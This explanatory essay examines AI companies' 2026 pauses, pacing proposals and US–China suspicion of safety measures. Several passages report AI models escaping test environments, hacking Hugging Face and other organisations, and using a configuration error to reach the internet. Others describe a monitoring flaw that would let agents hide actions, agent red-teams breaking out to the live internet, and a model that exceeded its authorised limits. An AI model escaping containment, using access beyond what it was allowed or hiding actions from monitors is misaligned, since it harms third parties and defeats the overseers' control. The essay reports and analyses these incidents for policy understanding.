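Another clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that OpenAI's precautions achieve less once an equally dangerous model exists elsewhere. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and may then adjust only if:

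- it judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it tells the public about the change;
- its own safeguards stay "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and it provides evidence of this.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, but the last condition does set a limit. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards of 4. OpenAI could drop to 5 but not to 3. A company using this clause can't become the least careful one, but it can lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

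OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when they judge whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient. A rival's dangerous model could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look adequate without OpenAI announcing any change.

Anthropic changed its policy more drastically. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up with their development. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February. It used the race argument to justify the change, saying that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their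 ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
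| It has "strong evidence" that all competitors at this level can make such an argument | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and to delay until it does |
| It has "strong evidence" that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

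No row covers the situation that originally worried Anthropic, a close competitor with an equally capable model and weak safeguards. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, and it doesn't say how large a "significant lead" is. A competitor that catches up can therefore free Anthropic from its promise to wait, regardless of the competitor's own safeguards.

Anthropic's old promise was less binding than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions mentioned that it might do so if other developers didn't adopt similar commitments. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

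Conditional promises aren't necessarily bad for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain pacing because each one's restraint depends on the other's. The promise in the second row of the table is a written version of that idea. But it requires strong evidence about every competitor at the frontier, so a single secretive company would stop it from applying.

### The employees' letter and the summer accidents

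In July 2026 an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" began to circulate among AI researchers. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that development would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not specify how.

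OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but the Center for American Progress notes that neither formally paused in response. The employees had addressed the letter to the government, not to their employers, so the companies could endorse it without pausing their own work.

The accidents had more effect. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped some research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives a second reason, early evidence that a forthcoming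 model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking.

OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August. By then it had resumed smaller training runs, but its largest planned run was still on hold (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). It restarted that run on 28 August.

Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level. It began a limited release on 3 September. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company was already rewriting that framework by then. The Critical rating led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, but there was no long halt after the announcement.

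Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had hacked outside organisations. The Center for American Progress says both companies paused training on their new models. Anthropic's post of 31 August describes a narrower response, in which it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Both companies had largely restarted by September.

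OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to the technology site 9to5Mac, and Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 two days later. Both companies had almost certainly begun work on these models before July. The launches show that neither company postponed its release, but they don't show whether either sped up to take advantage of OpenAI's troubles.

### Matching pledges and a second pause

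On 12 September, Amodei called for pacing AI development and committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Altman agreed that the industry should pace development and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Fudenberg and Koh note that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk also voiced support for pacing.

The Indian broadcaster ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg had suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position is coherent, because a company can delay a product it thinks is unsafe without supporting a slowdown across the industry.

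Altman's pledge is the clearest case in 2026 of one AI company matching another's safety commitment. It was a relatively small commitment, since accepting evaluators doesn't require a company to stop training. But evaluators could make a later slowdown easier to sustain, because rivals need to know what is happening inside each other's companies.

In an earlier pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

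OpenAI's second pause began about a week after Altman's pledge. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. Still, there were serious faults to repair, which suggests that the pause was more than a public-relations gesture.

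Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Reuters reported. That was two days after OpenAI's pause began, but the pause became public only around 25 September, so Anthropic may not have known about it. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access, on 30 September, according to the technology site 9to5Google. Google could have known about the pause by then. Neither launch contradicts the company leader's support for pacing, because supporting a coordinated slowdown doesn't commit a company to waiting whenever a rival has to repair its security.

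The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' account of the report.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back, although training had resumed seven weeks earlier. OpenAI wrote that it was "pacing the development and release of our models" and that its new safety requirements slowed releases. By pacing, it meant waiting until its models met its own standards, whatever its competitors did.

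### Did anyone stop because a rival stopped?

A convincing example would be a company that had no accident of its own but delayed a training run because a competitor had paused. None of the pauses in 2026 fits that description. Meta's delay comes closest, but Zuckerberg attributed it to concerns about Meta's own model.

Anthropic's summer pause is harder to interpret because it overlapped with OpenAI's. The two companies had similar accidents, which is enough to explain why both stopped. The attack on Hugging Face may have made Anthropic look harder for problems in its own systems, in which case it was responding to OpenAI's accident rather than its pause.

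The companies responded differently to the letter and to the accidents. Both said that the world would benefit from slower development, but they stopped work only when their own systems had failed. An accident gives a company selfish reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits and further break-ins. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A pause after an accident can also end once engineers repair the faulty environment, whereas nobody has agreed when a general slowdown should end.

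However, these pauses were a poor test of whether companies would slow down when a rival does. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause only after it had resumed some training, and its second pause lasted less than two weeks. A competitor would have had little time to find out and respond. Companies might behave differently if a rival announced a three-month pause in advance and invited them to join, but nobody tried this in 2026.

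The US government also caused some of the slowing. Besides the June licence order to Anthropic, it got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for American Progress. These restrictions are not evidence of how companies respond to voluntary restraint.

### What the pauses cost

The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. America's lead over China is probably six to eight months, so even if OpenAI had made no progress on those days, the pauses would have shortened that lead by less than a month. Pauses this short are a weak basis for claiming that restraint would give China the lead.

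American companies are much closer to each other. In early September, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on its index, 53. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. OpenAI was no longer tied for first, but probably not because of the September pause, which began only two days before Opus 5.5 came out. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may have hurt OpenAI more, since it had no newer model to release in response that autumn, though it is unclear how well GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored.

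The permanent safeguards could set a company back more than either pause. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. If that applied to everything OpenAI does, it would use roughly two months' worth of compute every year. A company that carries this overhead while its competitors don't falls a little further behind each month, which gives it a stronger reason to want common rules than a short pause does.

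### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Competition law is an obstacle to an agreement among companies to slow down. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among rivals to delay better products could easily look like such an agreement, because customers would lose the benefits of competition.

AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety might still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable, even where safety was at stake. AI companies could argue that their case is different because a catastrophe would harm people who never bought the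 product, but they would be taking a legal risk.

AI companies that slowed down would also face suspicion about their motives. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* links to a story about accusations that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI are slowing AI progress. The story's headline presents safety and market control as possible motives.

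Governments could remove much of the legal risk by ordering the slowdown themselves or passing an exemption. This may be part of why Anthropic called for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". OpenAI has similarly asked for international standards, partly to solve what it calls collective action problems.

Competition law restricts agreements between competitors, and a company that postpones a training run on its own hasn't made one. Fear of an antitrust case could explain why the companies didn't sign a joint pause in 2026, but not why OpenAI's rivals kept launching models while OpenAI's training was on hold.

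## Why would a rival read a safety measure as containment?

A government order could protect American companies from antitrust cases, but it would not bind Chinese companies. A slowdown in both countries would need the Chinese government's agreement, and it may see the request as an attempt to keep China behind.

A rival could have four reasons to read a safety measure as containment. First, many safety measures do hold somebody back. Second, a freeze hurts a follower more than a leader. Third, outsiders can't see a proposer's motives. Fourth, people tend to think less of a proposal when it comes from an adversary. Only the last reason involves a bias, and even that bias is partly reasonable.

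### One measure, two effects

A ban on selling chips to a rival can be a safety measure and containment at once. In Gan's model, a race between two labs is safer than a race among three. Removing the third lab would make everyone safer, including its owners, but the owners would lose any chance of winning. They could agree that removing their lab reduces the risk and still object to it.

Other measures shift the balance in different ways:

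| Measure | How it could lower risk | Whom it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling advanced chips to China | Fewer developers can train dangerous models | China |
| Restricted access to a model that is good at hacking | Fewer attackers can use it | Anyone without access, who also can't use it to find their own flaws |
| One cap on compute for every developer | The largest training runs stop | Whoever has the most compute, currently American companies |
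| Sharing safety techniques with a rival | Fewer accidents | Nobody, and it may help the rival |

The concern in the last row is more American than Chinese. In a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Imbrie and Kania point out that cooperation on AI safety could prevent accidents between great powers, but could also make the technology more reliable, which would help a competitor deploy military AI sooner. An American official could therefore suspect a Chinese offer of safety cooperation for the same reason a Chinese official suspects an American limit.

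The charge of containment is much stronger against some of these measures than others. The top American labs have roughly 16 times the compute of the top Chinese ones. A common cap at four times the Chinese level would make the American labs give up three-quarters of their compute and leave the Chinese labs room to grow, so a complaint that it was containment would be hard to take seriously. The charge would be stronger against a rule that held each side at its current level, because that would preserve the American lead.

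### What a freeze costs each side

If both sides stop where they are, both give up further progress, but the leader no longer has to worry about being overtaken, while the follower also gives up its chance of taking the lead.

A freeze can make both sides safer and still leave the follower worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being first is worth 100 to either side and the follower has a 30 percent chance of overtaking if nobody stops. A freeze removes that chance, so the follower loses 30 in expected value and the leader gains 30. Suppose also that each side would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. If the freeze makes a catastrophe 2 percentage points less likely, each side gains 20 from the added safety, which leaves the leader 50 better off and the follower 10 worse off. If it lowers the risk by 5 points, both gain overall, but the leader gains 80 and the follower only 20.

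In this example, the follower should refuse any freeze that lowers the risk by less than 3 points, even if it believes everything the leader says about the danger. The leader would benefit even from a freeze that did nothing for safety, so its enthusiasm for one is poor evidence that it cares about safety.

This reasoning assumes the follower expects to catch up. A follower that expects to fall further behind, as China might under tighter chip rules, would be better off with a freeze, which gives the leader reason to be suspicious. How much a freeze hurts each side also depends on what that side wants. If Chan is right about Chinese policymakers' priorities, a freeze on frontier models would hurt them less than it would hurt a government set on reaching AGI.

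Under Aschenbrenner's plan, as Rendall and colleagues describe it, Washington would first secure its lead and then use that position of strength to oversee the building of an international safety regime. China would have to accept limits when it was weakest, so a Chinese official could reasonably read the plan as a proposal for American dominance. A leader could instead offer to let the follower catch up before both slow down together, as in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct.

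### Why a promise carries little information

A proposer who wants safety and one who wants an advantage may say the same thing, so a rival can tell them apart only by behaviour that differs between the two. Political scientists call such behaviour a costly signal. It shows good intentions because a side with bad intentions would not make the sacrifice it requires.

Suppose an observer is 60 percent sure that a proposer is seeking an advantage. The proposer then publicly calls for restraint, which requires no sacrifice. Advantage-seekers would do this 80 percent of the time and sincere actors 90 percent. Out of 100 proposers like this one, 60 would be advantage-seekers, of whom 48 would make the call, and 40 would be sincere, of whom 36 would. After hearing the call, the observer should lower the estimated chance that the proposer is an advantage-seeker only slightly, from 60 percent to 57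 percent (48 out of 84).

Now suppose the proposer makes a major concession, such as letting foreign inspectors into its own data centres. Only 10 percent of advantage-seekers would do that, compared with 70 percent of sincere actors. The concession would therefore come from 6 advantage-seekers and 28 sincere actors, so the observer's suspicion falls to 6 out of 34, or about 18 percent.

| Observer's suspicion at the start | After a cheap call | After a costly offer | If the costly offer never comes |
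|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 18% | 82% |
| 90% | 89% | 56% | 96% |

After one costly offer, a very suspicious observer still thinks it more likely than not that the government is seeking an advantage. A second offer, equally informative and independent of the first, would lower that probability to about 16 percent. Three in ten sincere governments wouldn't make the costly offer, perhaps because their generals object to inspectors, and the observer will then trust them less than before, as the right-hand column shows.

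A rival can't judge a company's intentions from the expense of a safety measure alone. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were expensive, but they followed accidents after which even a purely selfish company would probably have stopped, so they gave a rival little evidence about OpenAI's intentions.

### How large the first step should be

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that two sides that only want safety can always find a way to prove it, however little they trust each other. They should start with a small step and take larger ones if it goes well. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out his model and tests it on people.

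In the model, each side is either benign or hostile and doesn't know which the other is. They play two rounds, in which each can cooperate or cheat. A benign side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it cheats a partner who cooperates. A hostile side gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it cheats a partner who cooperates. Either kind gets 0 if both cheat, and −1 if it cooperates and the other cheats. First-round payoffs are multiplied by α, so α sets how much is at stake in the first round compared with the second.

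The first round reveals intentions if benign sides cooperate in it and hostile sides cheat. Let *t* be trust, the probability that the other side is benign. A hostile side that cheats immediately expects 2α*t*. If it pretends to be benign, it expects α(2*t* − 1) in the first round and then 2*t* from cheating its trusting partner in the second. So a hostile side gains by pretending unless α is at least 2*t*.

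A benign side that cooperates expects α(3*t* − 1) in the first round and 2*t* afterwards. If it cheats out of caution, it expects α*t* in the first round and nothing afterwards, because its partner no longer trusts it. It will risk cooperating if α is at most 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), or at any α once trust reaches one half.

| Trust (*t*) | Smallest first step that exposes a hostile side | Largest first step a benign side will risk |
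|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% of the second | 400% |
| 20% | 40% | 67% |
| 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 5% | 10% | 11% |

As Kydd says, some suitable first step always exists in this model, but with 10 percent trust, it has to be worth between 20 and 25 percent of what comes later. Nobody could measure the stakes of an AI agreement that precisely. A small exchange of test results might risk too little to prove anything, while a joint limit on training might be too dangerous to try first.

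Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play the game for money in 18 sessions. A computer assigned each player a benign or hostile type and told them the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if right.

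The signals worked roughly as Kydd predicted. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85 percent when it was worth twice the second. Two benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first step was medium-sized.

However, people cooperated far less than the model predicts, and initial distrust did lasting damage. When players had only a one-in-three chance of facing a benign partner, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when the first steps were medium-sized. This partly supports scholars such as Rosato, who think that great powers will nearly always compete. The students were strangers, though, and unlike governments, they could not talk to each other or try again to build trust with the same partner.

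Some evidence suggests that politicians respond to costly signals too. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer's research page describes a 2018 experiment with members of the Israeli parliament. Both paying a cost in advance and making it costly to back down later changed their views. How much each politician believed the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy. But the signals were meant to show resolve. A government that wants to seem harmless has a harder task, because it has to make itself weaker.

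### Proposals from an adversary

Reactive devaluation means thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described it in 1988, and Ross wrote a chapter about it in 1995, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*.

In an early experiment, Stillinger and her colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to make drastic cuts in their nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90 percent thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. The figure was 80 percent when they attributed the same plan to unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent when they attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader.

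Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, used real proposals from an ongoing conflict. Israeli Jews thought less of a plan their own government had written when they believed it came from the Palestinians. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both thought less of a Palestinian plan when they believed the other side had written it. Prior opinions also mattered. Arabs and hawkish Jews thought a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people, while dovish Jews did not.

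*Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that these reactions aren't necessarily irrational. When people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is useful evidence. A pedestrian who knew nothing about missiles could sensibly assume that Gorbachev would only propose what suited the Soviet Union.

A measure that prevents an AI catastrophe can benefit both the United States and China, since both would suffer from one. The mistake is to treat it like a disputed piece of land, where one side's gain is roughly the other's loss. If China supports such a measure, that shows China expects to benefit from it, but the United States could benefit too.

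In three large experiments, Kertzer and three co-authors found that groups were just as prone as individuals to reactive devaluation and similar biases, whether or not the group had a leader. In another experiment, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised it less when they received new information. A costly signal may therefore affect a national security council less than the calculation for a single observer suggests.

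### Does seeing the other side's view help?

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek used a survey experiment on the public in the United States and China to test whether considering the other side's view reduces suspicion. They found the kind of thinking that drives a security dilemma in both countries, and more of it among the Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but it often made them favour escalation. This suggests that suspicion doesn't come only from failing to see how one's own actions look from abroad. The effect depended on what people already believed. For example, an American who imagines how Beijing sees the world may imagine a government planning to dominate it.

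Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tried other remedies. They surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, and prompted people to think about one of four things that should calm a rivalry:

- that defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, which is one of Jervis's conditions;
- that the two economies depend on each other;
- that both countries have nuclear weapons;
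- that each side's fear feeds the other's.

None of these reminders appeared to ease people's sense of threat much. A real change in weapons or policy might still do so, but a survey can't test that.

These were ordinary citizens, not the government officials who make the decisions. But Kertzer also compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups. People in American defence circles have also given the warning about empathy. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a study of how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, treats perspective-taking as a remedy that carries its own risks.

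How leaders describe a deal at home can also spoil it. The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page summarises an experiment from the US–China trade war. The Chinese government could make backing down more acceptable to its public by presenting the outcome as a win. A US claim of victory could undermine that effort, even if the United States was the side backing down. An American president who presented a joint AI slowdown to voters as a victory over China could make it harder for Beijing to accept.

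### When the suspicion is correct

A rival sometimes reads a safety measure as containment because it is containment. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated cuts in their long-range nuclear weapons, and both claimed to want "strategic stability", roughly a balance in which neither side has reason to strike first. Cameron (2025) argues in *Negotiating Primacy* that each side used the phrase to make its own aims look legitimate, and that the United States succeeded in using it to tip the nuclear balance in its favour. In Cameron's account, the treaty the two countries signed in 1991 was a victory for the American idea of stability, though it looked like a compromise with the Soviet one. On that account, a Soviet negotiator would have been right to suspect that the language of safety was serving American advantage.

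Chinese officials can see from public statements that some influential Americans want to hold China back. In an August 2026 essay, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He was not proposing a safety measure, but people who want to slow China for competitive reasons can support safety measures that would have that effect.

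A rival can look for signs of which motive is at work. The most useful ones are hard to fake.

| What to look at | Suggests a sincere measure | Suggests a self-serving one | How hard to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to stop | The proposer too, at a level that affects it | Only the rival | Hard |
| Who can check | Inspectors visit both sides | Only the rival opens its doors | Hard |
| The proposer's record | It wanted the same rule when it was behind | It discovered the danger after taking the lead | Hard, since this takes years |
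| What the follower gets | A chance to catch up, or access to defensive tools | Nothing for giving up its chance to lead | Fairly hard |
| Scope and duration | Covers specific dangers and ends when they do | Covers a whole industry indefinitely | Fairly easy |
| The explanation at home | The same as the one abroad | It will help us win | Easy |

A sincere proposer can fail several of these tests, for instance by refusing to admit inspectors because it wants to protect military secrets. It may also want both safety and a lead, which the calculation with two kinds of proposer leaves out. Amodei, for example, wants both slower development and an American lead. Someone who believed everything he wrote about the danger could still conclude that his plan would keep China behind.

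Anthropic's handling of Mythos looks partly like a safety measure and partly like containment. The company gave up sales by withholding the model from the public, and most American customers went without it too. A company seeking only an advantage would probably not have accepted that much. But Anthropic alone chose who got access, and it offered the Chinese institute no other way to find the flaws in China's software. The November 2026 rule on rented chips is a much clearer case. Even unbiased Chinese officials could read it as containment, because it places no limit on what American labs may train and offers Beijing nothing in return.

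## How have Beijing and Washington read each other's safety proposals?

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei urged both slowing AI development and keeping China behind. Chinese officials and state media focused on the second plea, and the essay gave them good reason to. Some also treated the danger from AI as a pretext, although their own government was warning about the same danger.

American officials are about as suspicious of China's proposals for governing AI as Chinese officials are of American ones, and both are partly right. The Americans see China's proposals as an attempt to write the rules and spread Chinese technology.

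### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it now helps build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

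He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he isn't asking for a halt. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying those weaker models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would get desks, badges and company computers, and Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.
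2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with the US government clearing away the antitrust problem.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in this order. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China within the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One of the higher levels is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares it to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles, and thinks it is barely possible.

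Amodei also has conditions. Stan quotes him asking that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and calling for a crackdown on smuggling and on the use of data centres outside China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. Amodei sets these conditions because he doesn't want China to speed up while the United States slows down. He believes AI could let the Chinese Communist Party dominate democracies militarily, and he promises that pacing can work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI".

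The New Indian Express counted three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing accident information with Beijing. A Chinese reader would have found little benefit for China in it beyond a safer world.

### The replies from Beijing

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded on 14 September. He said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served no one's interest, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

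The English word "fear-mongering" suggests that Guo was denying that AI is dangerous. His Chinese words, as the Hong Kong news service etnet reported them, are closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". He could have meant stories about the threat from AI, the threat from China, or both, since the essay contained both. The English version may therefore make the ministry look more dismissive of AI's risks than it was.

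Reports differ on whether the commerce ministry also replied to the essay. Stan writes that the ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", and mocks the ministry for treating a personal blog post as White House policy. KPBS, an American public broadcaster, reports that the ministry was instead responding to the distillation advisory from the FBI and two other US agencies, and that it accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

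The KPBS version seems more likely. The two quotations are similar enough to be translations of the same statement, and one would expect a commerce ministry to answer an accusation from a foreign government. Two later Global Times reports about the slowdown debate also quote the foreign ministry, not the commerce ministry. If the KPBS version is right, the commerce ministry didn't confuse Amodei with the White House.

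The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* describes an editorial in the state-run China Daily about the AI slowdown backed by Amodei, Altman and Musk. The editorial called their support a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared their proposal to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". It said the United States, having failed to stop China with curbs on chips, was now trying restrictions on software. But it also recommended cooperation on problems that neither country could manage alone, and welcomed the planned talks on AI safety.

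The Global Times editorial that used the phrase "Cold War playbook" accused Amodei of wanting to exclude China from the governance of AI altogether. According to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, it also argued that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control". The newspaper therefore used the danger Amodei described as an argument against his plan.

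Over the following days, the paper quoted experts with different complaints. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade told Global Times that talk of runaway AI was a packaged story and a face-saving excuse for companies whose enormous investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

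### How well the charges fit the essay

The charge that Amodei wants to keep China behind is true. He says so, and Anthropic had said so before. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says the present task is largely to decide "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Amodei told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China".

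Anthropic's record counts against the idea that safety is a cover story for chip controls. It had openly asked for the controls on national security grounds long before it asked for a slowdown, so it didn't need the slowdown to justify them. Adding the slowdown made the package less attractive in Washington, where Trump called the push for one a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

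The claim that Amodei would exclude China from AI governance is partly right. His third step is an agreement with China, which he says global pacing will require. But the democracies would probably have agreed on standards among themselves by then, and China would be joining a system it had no part in designing, so China Daily's joke about the club is fair.

The support for slowing down from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is weak evidence of a "coordinated play" to contain anyone. They endorsed the essay in general terms but didn't specifically address its demands about China, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*.

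Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, made the most sweeping charge when he told Global Times that American officials who refuse to slow down and American companies that want to are both trying to preserve the American lead. He also predicted that no company would slow down, because each wants only the others to. That prediction can be tested, and Anthropic had indeed committed itself only to the evaluators. But if racing and slowing down both count as containment, no American policy on the speed of AI could be evidence against his charge.

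American critics read the same text the opposite way. Leavy (2026) is headlined *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The plan can look like either a gift to China or a plot against it because it combines chip controls with a slowdown. China would fall further behind if the controls were strict and the slowdown mild, but it would gain if the slowdown happened and the controls leaked. Beijing assumed that the controls it disliked would work, and the American critics assumed the same of the slowdown.

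Some American critics came close to the Chinese position. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He also asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A security dilemma starts with that question, and anyone proposing a large permanent lead should have an answer.

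Amodei's language may also have done some damage, though Chinese officials probably care more about access to chips. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, argues that a government won't negotiate after being called a "grave danger". The writer cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but concedes that the study didn't cover leaders.

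### The danger that Beijing recognises

On the day Guo made his remarks, China published an updated safety governance framework for AI. An official standards body wrote it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The drafters see a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", the development that worried Amodei most. They write that the possibility of AI's speed and direction exceeding human control "demands attention and vigilance".

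Official standards take months to write, so the framework can't have been a reply to an essay published two days earlier. Its first version, published in September 2024, already listed the risk that AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Chinese regulators have therefore taken loss of control seriously, at least in official documents, for two years.

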